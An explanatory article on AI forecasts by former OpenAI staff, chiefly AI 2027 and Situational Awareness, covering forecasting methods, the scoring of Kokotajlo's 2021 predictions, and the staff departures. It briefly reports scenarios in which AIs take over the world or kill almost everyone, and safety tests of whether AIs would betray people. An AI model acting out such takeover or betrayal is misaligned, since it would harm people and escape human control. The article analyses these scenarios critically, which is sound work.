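# Scenario forecasts and strategy essays by former frontier lab staff

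## What scenario forecasts and strategy essays are, and how to read their dates

Since 2024, several former employees of the leading AI companies have published long accounts of where AI is going, with dates attached. Two became far better known than the rest. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), a series of essays, Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that AI could plausibly do the work of an AI researcher by 2027, that systems smarter than any human would follow by the end of the decade, and that the US government would have some AI project of its own by 2027 or 2028. *AI 2027* (2025), by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, is a story in which a fictional American company, OpenBrain, automates its own research during 2027 while China stays close behind with a stolen model. The story has two endings. In one, the race continues and AIs kill almost everybody in 2030. In the other, OpenBrain slows down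 for a few months and manages to build AIs that share its goals.

*AI 2027* is a scenario forecast, a dated story of one possible future that its authors consider among the most likely. *Situational Awareness* is a strategy essay. Aschenbrenner predicts what is coming and argues from that for what governments and companies should do, though a reader can accept the forecast and reject the advice. One chapter covers trend lines in computing, for example, and another covers guarding the labs' secrets from the Chinese state.

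In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind *AI 2027*, published *AI 2040*, a prescriptive scenario (a dated story of what the team thinks should happen). It has much the same form as *AI 2027*, but the team calls it "a recommendation, not a prediction". In it, the American and Chinese governments hold back superintelligence (AI far better than the best humans at every cognitive task) until 2040. Without that intervention, superintelligence in the story would have come in 2030, so 2040 is not the date the team expects.

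*AI 2027* had taken the opposite position just as firmly. Its stated goal was predictive accuracy, and in a footnote, reproduced in Manuel's repost on the Effective Altruism Forum, the authors denied mixing prediction with recommendation and said they hoped their story would not come true. The document is still not neutral. In the foreword the authors also hoped to start a conversation about how to steer towards better futures, and a forecast of catastrophe works as a warning even without advice.

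"Former frontier lab staff" means people who worked for a company that trains the most capable models, left it, and then wrote for the public. OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner in April 2024. The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* reports that he says he had sought outside comments on a safety document, which OpenAI considered a leak of sensitive information. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, joined OpenAI in 2022, worked on governance and scenario planning, and broke with the company in 2024.

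He is also the only one of the five authors whose biography lists a job at a frontier lab. Eli Lifland is a forecaster with a strong competitive record, Thomas Larsen came from AI safety research and advocacy, and Romeo Dean was a student at Harvard. Scott Alexander, a blogger, rewrote the text to make it readable. On its *About Us* page, the AI Futures Project thanks three other former OpenAI staff for comments on drafts. They are Miles Brundage, Steven Adler and Richard Ngo, who all left the company in late 2024.

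### The vocabulary

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do most cognitive work as well as people can, but writers differ on what counts as "most". In *From GPT-4 to AGI*, the first chapter of his series, Aschenbrenner means a system that could fully do the job of an AI researcher or engineer. The AI Futures Project prefers a stricter test, AI better than the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. A system that could completely take over sixty out of a hundred kinds of desk job, including AI research, would be AGI by Aschenbrenner's definition but not by the AI Futures Project's. The choice of definition can move a forecast by decades. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) cites a 2023 survey of AI academics in which the median answer for AGI was 2047 on one definition and 2116 on another.

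An order of magnitude (OOM) is a factor of ten. A hundredfold increase is two OOMs, and a threefold increase is about half of one. Aschenbrenner counts in OOMs because the quantities he follows grow by multiplication. He relies on estimates that OpenAI used 3,000 to 10,000 times as much computation to train GPT-4 as for GPT-2 four years earlier, an increase of three and a half to four OOMs.

Effective compute measures added computation and better methods on a single scale. Suppose a company uses 100 times as much computation for its next model, and its researchers have meanwhile found a way to get the same results with a tenth of the computation. Effective compute has then grown by a factor of 100 × 10 = 1,000, or 2 + 1 = 3 OOMs. Aschenbrenner leaves gains from what he calls "unhobbling" off this scale because they are hard to measure. Unhobbling means changes, such as tools or longer reasoning,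 that let a model use abilities it already has.

Forecasters came to use the time horizon more than any other measure of AI's ability to do long pieces of work. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, explains it in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and times them. It then runs a model on the same tasks and fits a curve of the model's success rate against the human time. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. For GPT-5, this was about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and was inconsistent on the rest. If the horizon doubles every seven months, a model with a one-hour horizon is followed 14 months later by one with a four-hour horizon.

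A model's time horizon is not how long it can work unattended, though people often read it that way. It is also a rough estimate. METR (2026) put Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at four hours and 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from under two hours to over twenty. It found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks where a model has to operate a computer by sight. Since May 2026, METR has warned that its tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

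Both texts center on an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in AI ability caused by AI systems doing AI research. Kokotajlo and colleagues track it with a progress multiplier. At a multiplier of 1.5, a lab with AI help makes as much progress in one week as its human researchers alone would make in 1.5 weeks.

### What it means to predict a year

A careful forecaster who gives a date for AGI has in mind a probability distribution over many years. The mode is the most likely year, and the median is the year by which the chance that AGI has arrived reaches 50%. The two are the same if the distribution is symmetrical, but most forecasters' distributions for AGI are lopsided, with a peak in the near future and a long tail of later years. Here is an invented example of what a forecaster might have written in early 2025.

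| Year of arrival | Chance | Chance by the end of that period |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 1% | 1% |
| 2026 | 8% | 9% |
| 2027 | 18% | 27% |
| 2028 | 14% | 41% |
| 2029 | 11% | 52% |
| 2030 | 8% | 60% |
| 2031–2035 | 17% | 77% |
| 2036–2045 | 12% | 89% |
| Later or never | 11% | 100% |

The mode is 2027, which has 18%, more than any other single year. The median is 2029, the year in which the running total passes 50%. The forecaster predicted 2027 in the sense that she would pick it if she had to bet on a single year. But she thinks it 82% likely that AGI will arrive in another year or never, and 73% likely that 2027 will end without it, so she expects 2028 to begin without AGI.

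*From GPT-4 to AGI* gives a reason for the spread to have this shape. Spending on AI can grow a thousandfold while it starts from a low base, but a training cluster that costs a hundred billion dollars or more is already near the limit of what companies and economies can pay for. Some gains from chips and algorithms can also be made only once. The scale-up therefore covers many OOMs this decade and few in the next. If it is enough, AGI comes soon, and if not, the wait may be long. Aschenbrenner concludes that people can reasonably disagree about the median, but that the most likely single year should fall late in this decade. The argument supports a hump and a tail, but it doesn't establish how much of the probability lies in each, and the median depends on that split.

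*AI 2027* has the same structure as the invented case. When the team began drafting it in January 2024, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2027. By publication in April 2025, his median was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031, according to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. Alexander explained in *Introducing AI 2027*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, that the story stayed in 2027 because that was still Kokotajlo's mode and because it "would be annoying to change". He suggested reading it as an "80th percentile fast scenario", which means there is roughly a one-in-five chance that things go that fast or faster.

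Several newspapers later reported that the authors had pushed back their date. They had, somewhat, but the reports got the size of the change wrong. As the AI Futures Project complained, The Guardian, The Independent and others compared the old mode with a newer figure of another kind, the output of a model run on median settings. In the table above, if one article quoted the forecaster's mode and the next quoted her median, her forecast would seem to have slipped by two years even though she hadn't changed her mind. The team accepts part of the blame because it had not reported its old medians prominently. The title has a year in it, but the medians were in a footnote, and the paragraph in the foreword that separates mode from median dates from November 2025, more than seven months after publication.

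### Keeping score

The Brier score is a standard measure of a forecast's accuracy. It is the squared difference between the probability given and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower is better. If 2027 ends without AGI, the forecaster in the table, who gave 27%, scores 0.27² = 0.07, while a forecast of 90% scores 0.81 and a forecast of 1% scores almost zero. If AGI does arrive by then, the three scores are 0.53, 0.01 and 0.98. A single outcome is weak evidence of who reasons well, because an extreme forecast that turns out right always scores better than a more cautious one. The method needs many questions, and these texts give explicit probabilities for only a few.

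Aschenbrenner gives hardly any probabilities. He calls AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible", later in the same chapter writes that "we are on course" for it, and then adds that the error bars are large. "Strikingly plausible" could mean 20% or 60%, so no outcome in 2027 would be strong evidence for or against his forecast.

The usual substitute is to check a text claim by claim. Alexander did this for a forecast that Kokotajlo had written in 2021. He found that American restrictions on chip exports to China had come in late 2022, not in mid-2024 as forecast, that AI had beaten humans at the board game Diplomacy about three years earlier than forecast, and that a predicted rise in AI-made propaganda had not happened. Alexander, who was working with Kokotajlo by then, still judged the whole remarkably accurate. He may be right, but whoever makes such a tally must decide which claims to count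 and whether the right event in the wrong year is a hit.

A conditional forecast applies only if its condition is met. "If nobody slows down, AGI will probably come by 2030" is neither right nor wrong if governments force a slowdown, so a forecaster who never says how likely a slowdown is can always use one to excuse a missed date. Forecasters can fix this by also giving the probability of the condition. Suppose the chance of AGI by 2030 is 60% if nobody slows down and 20% if somebody does, and the chance of a slowdown is 25%. The overall chance is then 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 20% = 50%. The same person can truthfully quote 60% or 50%, so readers need to know whether a figure is conditional or overall.

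### The price of detail

A scenario can never be more probable than its least probable detail. If it has ten independent details, each 80% likely, the chance that all ten come true is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. Real details are seldom independent (fast progress makes theft by a rival state more likely, for instance), so multiplying their probabilities can make a scenario look less likely than it is, but adding a detail never makes it more likely. Readers still tend to find a vivid chain of events more believable than a bare claim, a mistake psychologists call the conjunction fallacy.

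In AXRP's *50* (2026), an episode of a podcast on AI risk, Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, said that he and his colleagues had tried to write down what they thought most likely on the large questions, then filled in specifics they knew to be improbable. For example, they had to give the AIs particular goals, and he recalled putting perhaps 10% or 20% on the ones they chose, so the chance of the whole story happening as written could be at most about 20%.

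Lifland also pointed out that a writer who picks the most likely event at every step gets a story that is too normal. If each month has a 3% chance of something very strange, the best guess for any one month is that nothing strange happens, but the chance of 24 uneventful months in a row is 0.97²⁴, or about 48%. A story made only of best guesses is therefore slightly more likely to be wrong than right on this point alone. He thought the team should probably have included more wild events, but recognized that critics would then have attacked each one.

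A similar effect makes the dates in these stories too early. Suppose that a project has three stages, and each has a 60% chance of taking six months and a 40% chance of taking eighteen. A story that gives every stage its most likely length ends after 18 months, which has only a 22% chance of happening. The most likely total is 30 months, at 43%. The story runs early because it includes no delays, and delays add up across stages. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote their scenario period by period, which exposed it to this error. It was partly protected because the overall schedule came from Kokotajlo's separate estimate of when AGI would arrive.

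Kokotajlo and colleagues accept these drawbacks because working out a whole picture makes them notice questions and connections they would otherwise miss, and because concrete claims let people check years later who was right. Lifland added in the AXRP interview that a scenario gives critics something definite to disagree with, and that it feels more real to a wide audience than an abstract argument does. This last reason deserves some suspicion, since it relies on the conjunction fallacy. The team wrote two endings partly because they worried that a single ending would make them look more confident than they were.

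The authors' confidence also varies within the story. For 2025 and 2026, they mostly extended existing trends in computing, algorithms and test scores. From 2027 on, AI-driven research changes those trends. The main development that year is the progress from AI that can mostly do a research engineer's job to AI that surpasses all humans at everything. The authors warn that this could plausibly happen five times faster or slower than they depict, taking anywhere from about ten weeks to five years.

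## 2021 to early 2024: a forecast by a future OpenAI employee, and two departures from OpenAI

The earlier forecast that Alexander checked claim by claim was *What 2026 looks like*, which Kokotajlo posted in August 2021 on LessWrong, a forum popular with people who worry about AI risk. Like *AI 2027*, it tells a story period by period. Kokotajlo imagined a history of 2022, then imagined 2023 as if that history had happened, and continued this way to 2026. Admirers of *AI 2027* often cite the 2021 post as a reason to take the later forecast seriously, so it matters how good the earlier one was and what he knew when he wrote it.

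Kokotajlo did not yet work at OpenAI when he wrote the post, and he had no inside access. He told Jasmine Sun in an interview that he left graduate school in 2019 for AI Impacts, a small think tank that forecasts AI. By 2021 he was at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that still lists the post among its publications, dated 6 August 2021. OpenAI hired him in 2022. ChatGPT came out that November, nearly sixteen months after the post, so Alexander's "two years" is too long.

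### The story he told

In the story's 2022, the big companies have models trained on images and video as well as text, and have tuned some into chatbots. People pay for the chatbots because they are fun, though intellectuals find them shallow. Programmers begin to build what Kokotajlo called "bureaucracies", systems in which several AI components call each other and check each other's output. In 2023 the largest models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train, and revenue covers the cost within a year or so. The hype is enormous, most of the new apps don't work, and self-driving cars are still not close to arriving.

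In the forecast, companies stop training bigger models in 2024 and refine the ones they have. Excitement about AI fades. The chip shortage eases as new factories open, while America and China fight over chips with export controls and tariffs. Russia, political campaigns and technology platforms all use AI to shift people's opinions. In 2025 AI matches human experts at Diplomacy, a board game in which players bargain and break their promises. Safety researchers set traps to see whether an AI will betray people when it could gain from doing so, but the results are ambiguous enough for people to interpret them however they like.

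In the forecast, AI assistants finally do useful work in 2026, thanks to the methods that had worked for the game Diplomacy. Hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots, and companies train the chatbots in how to talk about their own feelings. The internet has split into four territories (the Western left, the Western right, China and Russia), each with its own censorship and propaganda. AI has still not sped up world economic growth.

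The story ends there, just before the part Kokotajlo considered most important. In a review he later added below the post, he wrote that in 2021 his median for AGI had been about 2029, and that AIs took over the world in his unfinished draft of 2027. He suspected that readers who expected AGI to be more than twenty years away had agreed with the story without noticing where it was heading. He said he stopped because he found takeover difficult and confusing to write about. Alexander suggested on Astral Codex Ten that the sequel never appeared because OpenAI limited what Kokotajlo could say in public. That may explain why he didn't return to it, but he had stopped a year before he joined the company. As a result, people can score his forecasts only for the years in which he expected AI to stay under control.

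### What he got right

A video that Luisa Rodriguez played on the 80,000 Hours podcast credits Kokotajlo with the usual list of successful predictions: the rise of chatbots, training runs that cost a hundred million dollars, chip export controls, and chain-of-thought reasoning.

Chain of thought is the most impressive of these. A language model produces text a small piece at a time, each from a single pass through the network, which is more like a snap judgment than reasoning. If the model writes down intermediate steps, later passes can build on them. Kokotajlo described this mechanism in 2021, with each pass leaving "notes-to-self" for the next. Researchers at Google published the method as "chain of thought" about six months later. But Kokotajlo was too pessimistic about how soon it would work. In his story, it still disappoints people in 2024 because the AIs get distracted and drift into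 gibberish. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length in this way, and it did far better than its predecessors at mathematics and coding.

He predicted that in 2025 researchers would no longer favor making models bigger and would instead let them run longer before answering. This was close to what happened, as o1 came out a few months before 2025. When Collier (2026) asked him how he had known, in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, he said he had looked at the existing technology and asked what the obvious next step was, and had been somewhat lucky with the exact years. He couldn't remember whether anybody was already working on such systems at the time.

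The export controls are a less remarkable success. The United States had put tariffs on Chinese goods in 2018 and had cut the Chinese company Huawei off from advanced chips by 2020. Kokotajlo was extending an existing conflict, though he did foresee that it would grow into a general fight over chips. Alexander marked him down because the broad controls came in late 2022, but the post puts the two countries in a "full-on chip battle" by 2024 without giving the year the controls start. Depending on how strictly the post is read, his error ranges from about two years to none.

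### What he got wrong

Meta's Cicero played Diplomacy well against people in 2022, earlier than Kokotajlo had forecast, although he told Collier that it was "kind of cheating". As he remembered it, Cicero did as well as humans only while its opponents didn't know they were playing against an AI. His larger mistake was expecting companies to get useful assistants by training language models on Diplomacy and then on many other games. The companies trained the models on mathematics, programming and web research instead. He also expected the assistants of 2026 to keep their users company in video games, and he now thinks he should have worked out how expensive that would be, since a model has to process a huge amount of visual data to follow a game in real time.

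The failed prediction about propaganda takes up far more of the story, because AI persuasion drives most of its politics from 2024 onwards. Kokotajlo conceded to Collier that he had "basically missed this". In 2021 several technology companies were policing political speech, and he had assumed that they would continue with better tools and that their opponents would build a separate internet. Instead, the companies largely stopped policing it. He then partly took back the concession, because people who run networks of fake accounts don't publish their results. He thinks the effect could be as large as he predicted or close to nothing. The prediction was too vague to count for much either way, since Kokotajlo himself can't tell five years later whether it came true.

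The chip shortage also got worse for some components when he predicted it would ease, and public excitement did not fade in 2024 as he expected. He also refers in passing to political campaigns before "Harris' election" that year, which Kamala Harris lost. Alexander leaves this out of his list of errors, perhaps because it has little to do with AI, but it is one of the few statements in the post that anyone can check without argument.

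### Who did the scoring

The most systematic evaluation is *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far*, a LessWrong post from February 2025. Its author graded everything in the story's first three years that he could treat as a prediction.

| Grade | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | All three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 7 | 5 | 7 | 19 |
| Partly right or unclear | 1 | 4 | 4 | 9 |
| Wrong | 1 | 1 | 5 | 7 |
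| Claims graded | 9 | 10 | 16 | 35 |

(The original gives totals of 8 for the partly right claims and 6 for the wrong ones, which is an addition error.) The share of claims that were fully right fell from 78% for 2022 to 44% for 2024, as one would expect of longer-range forecasts. The grader had the impression that the technical claims did better than the social ones, and that Kokotajlo had if anything underestimated AI's capabilities. But in a comment under his own post, Kokotajlo admitted that he had expected the models of December 2022 to be somewhat better than the ones the public could use.

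These grades are rough, since the grader spent about an hour on them and relied mostly on intuition. He later had an AI model search the same text, and it found two predictions he had overlooked. Deciding what counts as a hit is also harder than the table suggests. The grader named the claim that 2024 would bring no substantially bigger models as one of Kokotajlo's best. When Collier suggested to Kokotajlo that this claim was a miss, because companies had trained some bigger models that year, Kokotajlo agreed.

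The grader was not wholly independent either. He changed several scores after hearing from Eli Lifland, who was then working with Kokotajlo on *AI 2027*, although Lifland didn't check every claim or endorse every score. Collier's scoring was an interview in which Kokotajlo marked his own work and she pushed back. Alexander was the least independent of the three. He had volunteered for Kokotajlo's project since October 2024, helping with writing and publicity, and he vouched for the old forecast in the post that launched the new one. He was open about his role. When he said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that the 2021 forecast was "almost exactly right", Kokotajlo told him he was overstating its accuracy.

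There is also little to compare the score with. The grader used a scale that the research group Arb had devised for judging famous futurists, on which Isaac Asimov averaged 0.82 out of 2 for correctness and Kokotajlo averaged 1.43. (The counts in the table give 1.34.) But Asimov's predictions were for 36 years ahead on average, while the graded part of Kokotajlo's post covered three and a half years at most, and the grader himself called the comparison somewhat unfair. It would be better to compare the post with equally detailed stories from 2021. Kokotajlo challenged his critics to produce one, but hardly anybody had written any. People also sought out this post because its predictions had turned out well, and they would have forgotten a bad one.

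Even so, the accuracy of the order of events is unlikely to be luck. In 2021, Kokotajlo foresaw that programs which predict text would become chatbots, that chatbots would learn to reason in writing, and that this would lead to agents that carry out tasks. He had roughly the right years for each step. This is good evidence that he can extend a technical trend over a few years, but much weaker evidence about an intelligence explosion, which the published part of the story never reached. When Collier asked how far his record should move her towards believing *AI 2027*, he answered "certainly not zero, but not infinite either."

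### Kokotajlo resigns

Kokotajlo worked on governance at OpenAI for about two years and resigned in April 2024. Gizmodo's *Daniel Kokotajlo* quotes his LessWrong profile, which says he left because he had lost confidence that the company "would behave responsibly around the time of AGI". He also told a reporter that he had joined hoping OpenAI would grow more careful as it got closer to AGI, and that he had gradually stopped trusting its leaders to do so.

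OpenAI paid its staff partly in equity, as units in a holding company. In an exit letter, OpenAI (2024) told a departing employee that these units would stop vesting on the last day of work. People who quit a company generally lose the equity they have not yet earned, but OpenAI also threatened equity that its leavers had already earned, which was unusual. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper described the agreement that OpenAI asked leavers to sign, in a passage that the programmer Simon Willison reposted on his blog. The agreement forbade them to criticize the company for the rest of their lives, and even admitting that it existed was a breach. Anyone who refused to sign could lose all their vested equity, which was probably worth millions of dollars.

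Kokotajlo refused, even though he estimated that his OpenAI equity made up at least 85% of his family's net worth. He wanted to keep the right to criticize the company later, but was not yet sure what he would want to say. He was still bound by the confidentiality agreement he had signed when he joined, so he could give his opinion of OpenAI but not reveal its secrets.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded on X the day after Piper's report. According to Getahun, in *Sam Altman addresses 'potential equity cancellation' in OpenAI exit agreements*, he said that the company had never used the clause and that he had not known about it. OpenAI also said that it would not take equity from people who refused to sign. Rodriguez and others introduce Kokotajlo as someone who gave up millions of dollars. If Altman's statement is accurate, it is safer to say that Kokotajlo risked the money.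 But he made the decision before these statements, when he expected to lose it. That is strong evidence that he meant what he said about OpenAI, though it doesn't show that his forecast was accurate.

### OpenAI fires Aschenbrenner

Aschenbrenner's career had been shorter. He grew up in Germany, entered Columbia University at 15 and graduated top of his class in 2021, according to The Straits Times' *Who is Leopold Aschenbrenner and why is Wall Street watching?* He then worked for the FTX Future Fund, a charity that Sam Bankman-Fried financed from his cryptocurrency business. He joined OpenAI after that business collapsed in November 2022, so he was there for less than eighteen months.

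Aschenbrenner worked on the Superalignment team, which OpenAI set up in 2023 to find ways of controlling AI much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, led it with Jan Leike. Aschenbrenner co-wrote the team's paper on whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one, an experiment used as an analogy for people supervising a superintelligence.

OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner in April 2024 for leaking information, as Fortune (2024) and others reported. He does not deny that he showed the safety document to people outside the company, but he says it held nothing sensitive. He attributes his dismissal to a memo warning that OpenAI's security was too weak to stop foreign spies from stealing its most valuable secrets. He sent the memo to members of the board, which he says angered the company's leaders. OpenAI has denied that the concerns he took to the board led to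 his dismissal. Outsiders have no good way to tell which side is right about how sensitive the safety document was or whether sharing it was the real reason for his dismissal.

Both men left during a wave of departures. Sutskever and Leike resigned in May. By August, nearly half of the OpenAI staff who had worked on the long-term risks of very powerful AI had left, according to an estimate Kokotajlo gave to Goldman (2024) in *Exodus at OpenAI*.

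Neither man's main job was to build OpenAI's flagship models. Kokotajlo was well placed to learn how its leaders planned for AGI and how seriously they took their promises about safety. Aschenbrenner did experiments on its models and complained about its security based on what he had seen. Both could have known about unreleased models and research results that they weren't free to publish. In the review beneath his 2021 post, Kokotajlo wrote that his views had changed mostly because of public information, and much less because of what he had seen at OpenAI. But he wrote that soon after ChatGPT came out, when he had been there for only a few months, so the review doesn't show how much he learned at OpenAI before he left.

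## June 2024: the argument of Situational Awareness

Aschenbrenner published his essays at the beginning of June 2024, about two months after OpenAI fired him. In a note at the front of the 165-page PDF, Aschenbrenner wrote that everything in it came from public information, his own ideas, general knowledge of the field or "SF-gossip", meaning talk among people who work on AI in San Francisco. Readers can therefore check most of the argument themselves, though not the gossip. It has five steps:

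1. By the end of 2027, effective compute will grow about as much again as it grew between GPT-2 and GPT-4.
2. Together with unhobbling, this growth will plausibly produce AI that can do the job of an AI researcher.
3. A lab will run millions of copies of that AI, and they will get to superintelligence within a year, or a few years at most.
4. The country that has superintelligence first will have a decisive military advantage.
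5. The United States must therefore build the computing clusters at home, guard the labs' secrets and eventually take charge of the work.

Much of the advice depends on the third step. If automated researchers sped up progress by only 50%, a lead of a few months would matter little, and the American government would have less reason to organize itself around keeping it.

### The count of OOMs

Aschenbrenner used estimates of training computation from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. *From GPT-4 to AGI* gives 4 × 10²¹ arithmetic operations for GPT-2, 3 × 10²³ for GPT-3, and between 8 × 10²⁴ and 4 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4. Over the previous 15 years, the computation used to train the leading models had grown by about half an OOM a year. He thought 2 more OOMs very likely by the end of 2027, because that would take a cluster costing tens of billions of dollars. He thought 3 OOMs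 plausible, though that would take a cluster costing $100 billion or more.

The evidence on algorithms was thinner because the leading labs had stopped publishing their methods. Between 2012 and 2021, the computation needed to recognize images with a given accuracy fell by about half an OOM a year. Epoch AI found a similar rate for language models, with a wider margin of error. Aschenbrenner credited better algorithms with 1 to 2 OOMs between GPT-2 and GPT-4 and expected another 1 to 3 by the end of 2027, with a best guess of 2.

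He also said that the cost of getting half the answers right on MATH, a set of high-school competition problems, had fallen almost a thousandfold in under two years. In a footnote, he multiplied a twentyfold fall by a thirtyfold one, which makes 600. As he admitted, this is the cost of running a model and may not track the cost of training one, so it only loosely supports the figure of half an OOM a year.

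| | GPT-2 to GPT-4 | GPT-4 to end of 2027 | Four years at the trend rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computation | 3.5–4 OOMs | 2–3 OOMs | 2 OOMs |
| Better algorithms | 1–2 OOMs | 1–3 OOMs | 2 OOMs |
| Effective compute | 4.5–6 OOMs | 3–6 OOMs | 4 OOMs |
| Unhobbling (not in the sum) | Base model to chatbot | Chatbot to agent | |

The low end of the range for 2027 is the sum of the two low figures, and the high end is the sum of the two high ones. Aschenbrenner's best guess within it is about 5 OOMs, a factor of 100,000, but he doesn't show how he calculated it, and the trend rates give only 4 over four years. The total reaches 5 if somebody builds the $100 billion cluster in time. It also comes close to 5 if the count runs from GPT-4's release in March 2023 to the end of 2027, because four years and nine months at one OOM a year gives 4.75.

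This matters because the argument needs a second jump as large as the first. An increase of 4 OOMs would be smaller than the lowest estimate of the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4, and 3 OOMs would fall short of that estimate by a factor of at least 30. The low end of Aschenbrenner's range therefore doesn't support his conclusion, but his best guess of a 100,000-fold increase in effective compute does. If GPT-4 took three months (about 130,000 minutes) to train, a lab with that increase could train it again in a little over a minute.

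Aschenbrenner could not measure unhobbling on this scale, but he thought its gains were roughly as large as those from computation. His best evidence comes from METR, which tested how well versions of GPT-4 could carry out tasks on their own. The base model succeeded at 5% of the tasks, and the version OpenAI released succeeded at 20%. With further training, tools and supporting software, GPT-4 succeeded at nearly 40%.

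He expected that by 2027 models would learn the background of a job as a new employee does, operate a computer as people do, and think for much longer before answering. GPT-4 could make good use of only a few hundred tokens (fragments of text, often words or parts of words) when working through a problem. His rough guess was that people think at 100 tokens a minute. At that rate, a few hundred tokens is a few minutes of work, and several million is months of work.

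To estimate what those 4 extra OOMs of thinking might be worth, he borrowed a result from the board game Hex, where 1.2 OOMs of extra computation during play could replace 1 OOM in training. If language models behaved the same way, 4 OOMs of thinking would be worth about 3 OOMs of training. Most research lacks the clear test of success that Hex has, so the figure is little more than an illustration. The general idea was good, and he published it three months before OpenAI released o1.

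### Why more computation might not produce a researcher

Two months after the essays came out, Kannegieter (2024) objected in *AI Timelines and National Security*, published on the legal site Lawfare, that their claim of imminent AGI rested on assumptions that needed more scrutiny. The assumption that most needs scrutiny is that OOMs can be converted into levels of human ability. Aschenbrenner compared GPT-2 to a preschooler, GPT-3 to an elementary schoolchild and GPT-4 to a smart high schooler. He argued that another jump of the same size would likely lead to models that outperform PhDs and the best experts in a field.

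He called the comparison "highly imperfect", but the forecast depends on it. OOMs of effective compute measure what goes into a model. Researchers had shown that test scores improve smoothly as this input grows, and OpenAI had published such a curve for coding problems across 6 OOMs. But nobody knew which score on which test would mean that a model could do a researcher's job. The curves don't show that equal increases in OOMs produce equal progress through the stages of human education, or that a research job is the next stage after high school.

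Aschenbrenner's best defense is the poor record of people who expected slower progress. When the MATH benchmark came out in 2021, the best models solved about 5% of it, and its creators thought it would be impractical to reach high scores just by building larger models. A year later the best score was 50%, far above what professional forecasters had predicted, and by 2024 it was over 90%. This is good evidence that models will pass any given exam sooner than most people expect. It is weaker evidence about research, because exam questions are short and have known answers, while researchers have to choose their own questions and may wait weeks to learn whether they chose well.

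Aschenbrenner also uses "AGI" to mean several things: models "as smart as PhDs or experts" that work beside people, a system that could fully replace an AI researcher, and systems that can automate almost every job a person could do remotely. Exam results best support the first meaning. The intelligence explosion requires the second, because if a model does most of a researcher's tasks very well but the rest badly, the pace of research still depends on people.

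Unhobbling is supposed to close this gap, but the lack of a way to measure it seriously weakens the argument. The METR result shows that the effect exists, since the same base model can do much more with the right training and tools. But when a model fails at a task, there is no independent way to tell whether it lacks the ability or something is keeping it from using an ability it has. Aschenbrenner assumed that most of GPT-4's failures were cases of unused ability. He could explain almost any weakness this way, and the number of OOMs can't be used to predict when that weakness will disappear. He did allow that unhobbling might not go far enough, in which case there would be expert chatbots but no automated coworkers.

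The data limit could also stop additional computation from making models more capable. Meta had trained its Llama 3 model on more than 15 trillion tokens. Common Crawl, a huge copy of the public web, contained about 30 trillion after simple deduplication, and academic work suggested that repeating the same text stops helping after about sixteen passes. Aschenbrenner conceded that without a new method the labs' progress would plateau however much they spent, and that there was "a very real chance things stall out".

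He expected the labs to find such a method. He argued that language models skim a textbook once, while a student stops to think, tries the exercises and discusses them with friends, so models ought to be able to learn more from the same pages. AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best players at Go, had begun with human games and then improved by playing against itself. He also quoted Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who guessed that a lack of data would not block progress. *Summary of Situational Awareness*, a digest written for the Effective Altruism Forum, said this guess deserved weight because Amodei presumably had access to secret information.

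He presumably did, but he was also running a company that needed investors to believe in further progress. The comparison with students shows that better learning from limited text is possible, since people do it, but not when the labs will work out how. The AlphaGo example is less encouraging than it looks, because every game a Go program plays against itself has a clear winner. Aschenbrenner recognized that finding an equivalent for language models was a key research problem, so it is odd that he gave it no number in a forecast built on counting orders of magnitude.

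### A hundred million automated researchers

The next essay, *From AGI to Superintelligence*, starts from AI that can do an AI researcher's job. AI research needs no laboratory benches or robots, Aschenbrenner argued, so a company could automate it before it automated most other work. He then estimated how many automated researchers one could run in 2027:

- He assumed tens of millions of AI chips. The arithmetic works with 30 million, each worth about $1 an hour in rent.
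- At the 2024 price of GPT-4 Turbo, a dollar bought about 33,000 tokens, so the chips could produce a trillion tokens an hour.
- A person who thinks at 100 tokens a minute gets through 6,000 an hour. The chips could therefore do the thinking of about 170 million people, which he rounds up to 200 million.
- Setting aside half of the chips for experiments leaves 100 million.

The calculation assumes that a much better model would cost no more per token than GPT-4 Turbo did. He justifies this by noting that GPT-4 cost about as much at its release as GPT-3 had. He adds that the company could instead run a million copies at 100 times human speed, for the same total of 100 million. But he cites a rule by which one copy running 25 times faster replaces 125 ordinary ones, so the total should fall by four-fifths. Mistakes like this hardly affect the argument, because even 1 million automated researchers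 would be thousands of times the research staff of a leading lab. It matters much more whether a token from the AI is worth as much as a token of an expert's thought. The essay takes this for granted, since it assumes that AI researchers as good as human ones already exist.

Aschenbrenner claimed that a million times more research effort would make research only ten times faster, enough to fit a decade of algorithmic progress, or about 5 orders of magnitude, into a year. He considered the shortage of computation for experiments the most serious obstacle. Automated researchers would have no more chips to test their ideas on than human researchers would, and might spend their time waiting for results.

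Aschenbrenner thought automated AI researchers could get ten times as much research out of the same chips. They could run small tests and extrapolate, as human researchers already do. The first Transformer, the design behind today's language models, trained on eight chips for a few days. They could also check their code so thoroughly that no experiment failed because of a bug. Colleagues at AI labs told him that avoiding mistakes and low-value experiments would reduce the computing power most projects need by a factor of 3 to 10. Because the automated researchers would have read every paper and every past result, they could often predict an outcome without running the test. Any gain in efficiency would also free chips for more experiments.

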